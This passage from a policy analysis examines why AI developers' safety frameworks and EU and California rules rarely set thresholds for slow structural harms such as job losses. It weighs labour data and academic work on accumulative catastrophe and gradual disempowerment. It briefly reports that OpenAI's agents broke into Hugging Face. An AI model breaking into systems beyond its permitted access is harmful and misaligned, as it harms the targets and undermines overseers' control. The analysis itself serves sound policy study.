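OpenAI's version of this figure omits serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could still count such an attack as severe harm, because it gives the figure as one example.

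SB 53 gives developers no particular reason to cite the International AI Safety Report either. It requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The report is none of these, because it reviews evidence and makes no recommendations.

The EU's rules on reporting incidents cover smaller harms. A signatory must tell the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model led to a person's death, and within fifteen days of learning that it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must take such incidents into account when it next compiles its list of risks. Repeated reports that a chatbot had made users ill could therefore give the AI Office grounds to ask why the company had not identified that risk as systemic. Incident reports are unlikely to add unemployment to the list, because losing a job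 to AI is not a serious incident under these rules.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem, impose fines, and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

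Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the Office's safety unit.

Enforcement began soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but Benifei's complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI missed the deadline.

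The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the AI Office can ask directly how a company dealt with the wide list of risks. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers, who might know which risks a company considered and dropped.

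SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the EU's maximum fine for a large developer. A company does not violate SB 53 by leaving risks to jobs or human autonomy out of its framework.

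## Why structural and systemic risks seldom become tracked categories

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to set a threshold for job losses, and no developer has set one voluntarily, even though developers are aware of the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the warning in January 2026 but had moderated it by May, when he spoke of automation as multiplying what workers produce.

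A lack of evidence is probably not the main reason systemic risks stay off developers' lists of tracked risks. Researchers have more data on employment than on most other systemic risks, and the International AI Safety Report covered job losses in its 2024 interim edition and in both full editions since. If evidence were the main obstacle, employment should have been among the first systemic risks to get a threshold.

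### The employment evidence in late 2026

The latest American figures are weak but hard to interpret. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) says economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, the workforce shrank by about 178,000, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. One economist he quotes took the figures as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Investment in AI even helped manufacturers, who added 13,000 jobs.

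*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the findings of a report on office work by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers not hiring people, rather than from workers losing their jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Its size also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

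AI may be affecting pay as well. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's Economic Index to identify the ones where people use AI most. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion or more a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Bengio and colleagues reviewed national studies from the United States and Denmark that also found no link between AI and overall employment.

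AI has probably changed whom some employers hire, and perhaps what they pay, but it has not caused mass unemployment.

### Job losses under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to meet all five of its criteria, so a single failure keeps a risk off the list.

| Criterion | Do job losses meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | A model does the work of junior staff, employers stop hiring them, and their incomes fall |
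| Measurable | Doubtful | Tests of office work may not predict employment |
| Severe | Depends on the definition | OpenAI doesn't say whether lost wages are economic damage |
| Net new | Probably | No software available in 2021 could do such a wide range of office work so cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably not | The losses build up over years, and governments can respond |

Researchers already test models on realistic office tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests may not reliably predict effects on jobs or pay, though the results give some idea of which occupations AI will affect. If a model can do most of an accountant's work, firms could employ fewer accountants. Accounting could also become so cheap that many more small businesses pay for it, and the number of accountants might rise. A test score can't show which will happen, though better research might help.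 The problem is also one of degree, since a biology test can't show whether anybody will attempt an attack either, and OpenAI asks only that a test closely track the potential for harm.

OpenAI's threshold for severe economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars. Edlich and Slok's estimate of $28 billion a year is well below that, but the losses under Amodei's 2025 forecast would reach it. The American workforce has roughly 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more of them out of work. If each had earned $60,000 a year, their combined annual loss would be $600 billion.

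Job losses are less clearly "economic damage". Suppose an insurer replaces a clerk who earned $60,000 with software that costs $5,000 and handles the same claims. The clerk loses $60,000, the insurer saves $55,000, the software company receives $5,000, and the economy produces as much as before. Something similar may already be happening on a large scale. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) notes that the main white-collar industries have kept growing since late 2022 while employing fewer people. If damage means lost output, job losses might not count, though OpenAI would surely count a large enough theft, which also moves money from one person to another.

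The last criterion is the hardest for job losses to meet. A country wouldn't lose 10 million jobs in a day, so its government would have time to pay benefits, retrain people or create work. Nobody knows how well these measures would work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, suggests that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to move to new jobs, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Studies of retraining have had mixed results. Still, a risk fails this part of the criterion if feasible remedies exist, even imperfect ones.

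Unemployment fails OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories mainly because of how OpenAI defines them. The wording is loose enough to allow the opposite answer, since people would feel the effects of 10% unemployment as soon as it existed. But the word "instantaneous" suggests that OpenAI meant to exclude harms that build up slowly. On that reading, unemployment could reach 20% over three years and still not qualify, unless governments had also run out of remedies.

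OpenAI could make the automation of work a Research Category instead, since those don't have to meet the five criteria.

### Job losses under Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic weighs several considerations together, so job losses aren't excluded by failing a single test. The first consideration is expected damage. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents scenarios from its economic research. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the scenarios where growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers suffer. In the most extreme one, unemployment rises to 11.9% and annual growth reaches 15.4% by 2030. The researchers give no probabilities, so the scenarios alone aren't enough to calculate expected damage.

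If Anthropic ranked threats by expected damage and counted only losses, mass unemployment would not need to be very likely to belong on its list. A 5% chance of losing $600 billion in wages has an expected damage of 0.05 × $600 billion = $30 billion. A pandemic that cost $28 trillion, the projection for COVID-19 that Anthropic cites, would have about the same expected damage at a probability of only 0.1%, since 0.001 × $28 trillion = $28 billion. But society also becomes far wealthier in the scenarios that harm knowledge workers, and if Anthropic subtracted that wealth, the expected damage could be negative. As with OpenAI, whether mass unemployment belongs on the list depends on whose losses count.

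Anthropic also looks for a clear role for AI in creating the risk. Evidence of AI's role in the missing jobs is currently poor, because interest rates and the pandemic could account for some of them. The risk to jobs therefore fails this criterion on today's evidence, but it might meet it later.

Historical precedent also weighs against making job losses a tracked category. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier automation caused displaced workers significant hardship, but strong gains in real wages followed for many people in the longer term. Anthropic makes an exception if there are specific reasons to expect AI to break a historical pattern. Its own policy framework on work provides such a reason, because it discusses AI as a general substitute for human labour, with effects that many people would find difficult to absorb.

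Finally, Anthropic gives more priority to threats that are hard to see coming. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes the company's plans for an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. Anthropic's researchers think they would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment, from 3% to 6%, in the 25% of occupations most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that no such doubling had happened by March. A good warning system would make job losses easier to see coming, which weakens the case for a threshold under Anthropic's criteria.

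However, this indicator could easily miss the kind of loss that Burning Glass and RAISE US describe. American statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate who has never been hired doesn't raise any occupation's unemployment rate.

Anthropic's list probably leaves out job losses because it is restricted to catastrophic risks, such as the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Mass unemployment could arguably qualify. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, told Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy". Anthropic is one of her organisation's main partners. Anthropic may think such an outcome is too unlikely or too limited to one country, but it doesn't say so in its Risk Report.

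### Whether the obstacles are technical

Frameworks may lack thresholds for structural and systemic risks partly because developers use them to assess a single model before its release, while harms to society build up across many models afterwards. OpenAI, for example, measures its Tracked Categories release by release, and a test of one model could not have detected a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs.

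But a safety framework can look beyond a single developer's models. Anthropic describes its February Risk Report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole. For each threat, the report aims to estimate both the risk that Anthropic's own models add and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A study of job losses would need the second estimate, but employment isn't among the four threats the report covers.

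The lack of a good test doesn't explain much either, because developers accept poor measurements when they consider a risk serious enough. Bengio and colleagues do say that deciding how much risk is acceptable is especially hard when a risk has wide effects on society. Yet Google has a threshold for manipulation without saying how large a change in people's beliefs would cross it, and Anthropic judged automated research largely by surveying 16 employees.

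The preference for sudden harms fits the evidence better, because developers have stated it in writing. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says frameworks are most valuable when AI adds to the danger, the harm would be severe and large-scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum reasons that such risks typically give developers too little warning to react. Its example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, a lower threshold than OpenAI's, so Edlich and Slok's $28 billion would meet the Forum's standard but not OpenAI's.

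Developers are less likely to track risks that cause harm slowly, but they still track some. The best example is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks even though faster research would do harm only indirectly and perhaps years later. Google likewise includes manipulation, even though it expects the harm to develop more slowly than harm from a cyberattack.

### Who causes the harm, who profits and who should act

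No single developer can prevent job losses, because employers could buy a similar model from a competitor. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem a market failure, because companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The same problem arises with biological weapons, since a terrorist whom one chatbot refuses may try another. OpenAI's rule for that situation allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. So OpenAI adapted its safeguards to competition and kept biological weapons on its list. The cases still differ, because investigators might trace an attack to one company's model but would struggle to do the same for a fall in graduate hiring.

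Profit gives developers another reason to avoid setting a threshold. Few customers want help with a biological attack, but many will pay for software that does an employee's work. Productivity gains and labour-market risks often come from the same uses of AI, so a developer might cross a job-loss threshold just by selling a successful product. Automated research is a counterexample, because it is worth a great deal to the companies that achieve it, yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all track it.

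Whether developers track a risk may depend more on the available safeguards than on revenue. A developer can offer its strongest hacking tools to verified security teams and block everyone else, which reduces the danger and keeps most of the sales. Job losses, however, come from ordinary customers using the product as intended. No filter can distinguish a request that replaces an employee from one that helps an employee, because the two may be identical. To reduce this harm, a developer would have to raise its prices, limit sales or withhold the model. Developers could object to those measures in good faith, and none has stated in a published framework or risk report that it rejected a threshold to protect revenue.

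Developers usually say that other people should deal with effects on society. OpenAI said this about persuasion, and Anthropic leaves employment to its economists and to governments. Developers have also put resources into addressing these effects outside their safety frameworks. Boak reports that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million and that its partners include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

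But governments are also responsible for public health and defence, and developers don't leave biological weapons to them. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and will contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. A threshold for job losses could similarly commit a developer to helping with public policy, without requiring a halt in development.

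The International AI Safety Report's lack of recommendations does little to explain why developers seldom track structural and systemic risks. The report makes no recommendations about biological and chemical weapons either, yet eleven of the twelve developers cover them.

The best explanation is therefore that developers define severe harm in a way that favours sudden events, and that they have no safeguard that would prevent job losses and leave their product intact. The technical difficulties affect the quality of a threshold more than whether a developer sets one.

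### The academic case for tracking slow harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges the preference for sudden events in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, interact and weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

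If she is right, a developer that compares each harm separately with a threshold for catastrophe could find every one acceptable and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose AI-written propaganda reduces trust in elections, job losses make voters angrier, and a cyberattack then disrupts the count. Each of the three might be too small to qualify as severe on its own. But a developer can't tell from the argument which combinations are dangerous or how close a society is to collapse.

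*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one way that slow harm could become permanent. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system plots against anyone. The effects could reinforce one another, because companies that earned more from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

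Job losses fail OpenAI's fifth criterion because governments can remedy them, but that assumes governments will still have strong reasons to do so. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might depend much less on its unemployed citizens. Mass job loss could then meet the criterion as an irremediable harm, even if it happened slowly.

The argument depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy, and economists disagree about whether that will happen. People without jobs would also still have votes in a democracy, and they might use them early enough to keep control. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related possibility, that losses of individual autonomy could add up until they damage society more broadly. They call it highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods to detect it. Kasirzadeh was in the writing group for that edition, as were Raymond Douglas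 and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the cautious wording is unlikely to come from ignorance of their work.

Risto Uuk and colleagues have studied what might reduce systemic risks. Their taxonomy of these risks, which draws on 86 papers, has 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. A developer could not easily set thresholds for all of them, and might do better to track a source that contributes to several risks, as Google and Anthropic do with automated research.

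*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and discrimination. The experts assessed 27 measures from the literature. The three that did best were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would work in each of the survey's four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures.

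Two of the three measures the experts favoured take place before release, when most safety frameworks apply. The experts expected them to help even with discrimination and harms to democracy, which weakens the claim that work before release is useless against harm to society. But the survey measured opinions rather than results. It also didn't cover employment among its four areas, and an auditor can check a model's answers for bias much more easily than its effect on future hiring.

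### Indicators and triggers

The most specific indicator for jobs, from Anthropic's researchers, is a doubling of unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Anthropic has also proposed government responses that seem to have set triggers. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June policy framework has three tiers tied to levels of unemployment. This resembles a safety framework in that a measurement determines the response, but the government would carry out most of the responses.

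Bengio and colleagues mention other things that policymakers can monitor, including AI adoption by people and firms, changes in pay and employment by occupation, and the skills employers ask for. Entry-level vacancies would be a useful addition, because they respond sooner than unemployment when employers stop hiring. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of vacancies was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the broader economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of national income, which would show a shift of earnings from workers to the owners of AI even if employment held up.

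All of these figures become available only after the harm has begun. OpenAI handled a similar problem for self-improvement by pairing a leading indicator (a superhuman AI research scientist) with a lagging one (a large and lasting increase in the speed of progress). A developer could do the same for jobs. The leading indicator might be the share of an occupation's tasks that a model can complete reliably for less than a worker's wage, and the lagging one might be a fall in hiring for that occupation.

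Under a hypothetical rule, a developer that found its new model could do 70% of junior paralegals' tasks at a tenth of the cost would have to give labour ministries monthly data on how law firms use the model. If entry-level vacancies at law firms then fell 15% further than in comparable professions, the developer would have to publish an assessment of its contribution to the fall and help pay for retraining. It would hold back the model only if a government asked it to.

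This rule avoids the worst problem with a threshold for jobs, which is that stopping one model would achieve little. But the comparison between professions could mislead if law firms were cutting jobs for some unrelated reason. A developer might also design its tests to stay below 70%, as it might with any threshold it sets for itself.

Other proposals would change how developers release their products. Bengio and colleagues list slower deployment, to give workers time to adapt, and a preference for AI that creates new work for people. They add that it is often hard to predict whether a system will replace workers or complement them, so a developer might slow down the wrong product.

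### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

Some defenders of narrow frameworks take effects on society seriously but think a safety framework is the wrong place to address them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments around the world generally recognise the dangers that frameworks now cover, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. It thinks this makes the covered risks well suited to safety engineering methods, such as technical risk assessments and defined thresholds. For example, two countries could easily agree that an engineered epidemic is intolerable but disagree about how much unemployment to accept in return for cheaper services.

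A developer that leaves out effects on jobs has a respectable precedent in other industries' safety standards, but it is still making a choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of international standard. A general standard for organisations defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on their objectives, which includes opportunities, while a safety standard defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI because that standard puts human life and physical integrity first. It also notes that the planning stage determines which kinds of impact receive emphasis.

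Narrow thresholds can also get results. In August 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities, together with the Hugging Face break-in, had made it more urgent to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. Engineers knew what the threshold referred to and could work on it, whereas a rise in unemployment would give them nothing comparable to fix. This doesn't prove that narrow frameworks are sufficient, since the agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

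The 2026 report's remark that layered safeguards may do less against systemic risks also supports the defenders. Layers give a developer several chances to stop the same dangerous event. If a model doesn't refuse a request for help with a weapon, a filter may block the answer, and if the filter fails, staff may notice the account. Job losses offer no such event to stop, because each use of the model is harmless and only the combined effect is a problem. Governments have better tools for dealing with that effect, such as unemployment insurance, taxes and public employment, and can apply the same rules to every developer. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

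These arguments are strong against letting one company's threshold decide how many people should work, but much weaker against a duty to measure and report, because governments need information that only developers have. A labour ministry can count vacancies, but it can't see which tasks law firms have handed to a model or what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic publishes some of this information voluntarily, and its safety framework would allow it to stop at any time.

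Governments may also have less time to act than the division of labour requires. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which of their scenarios is coming true. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.
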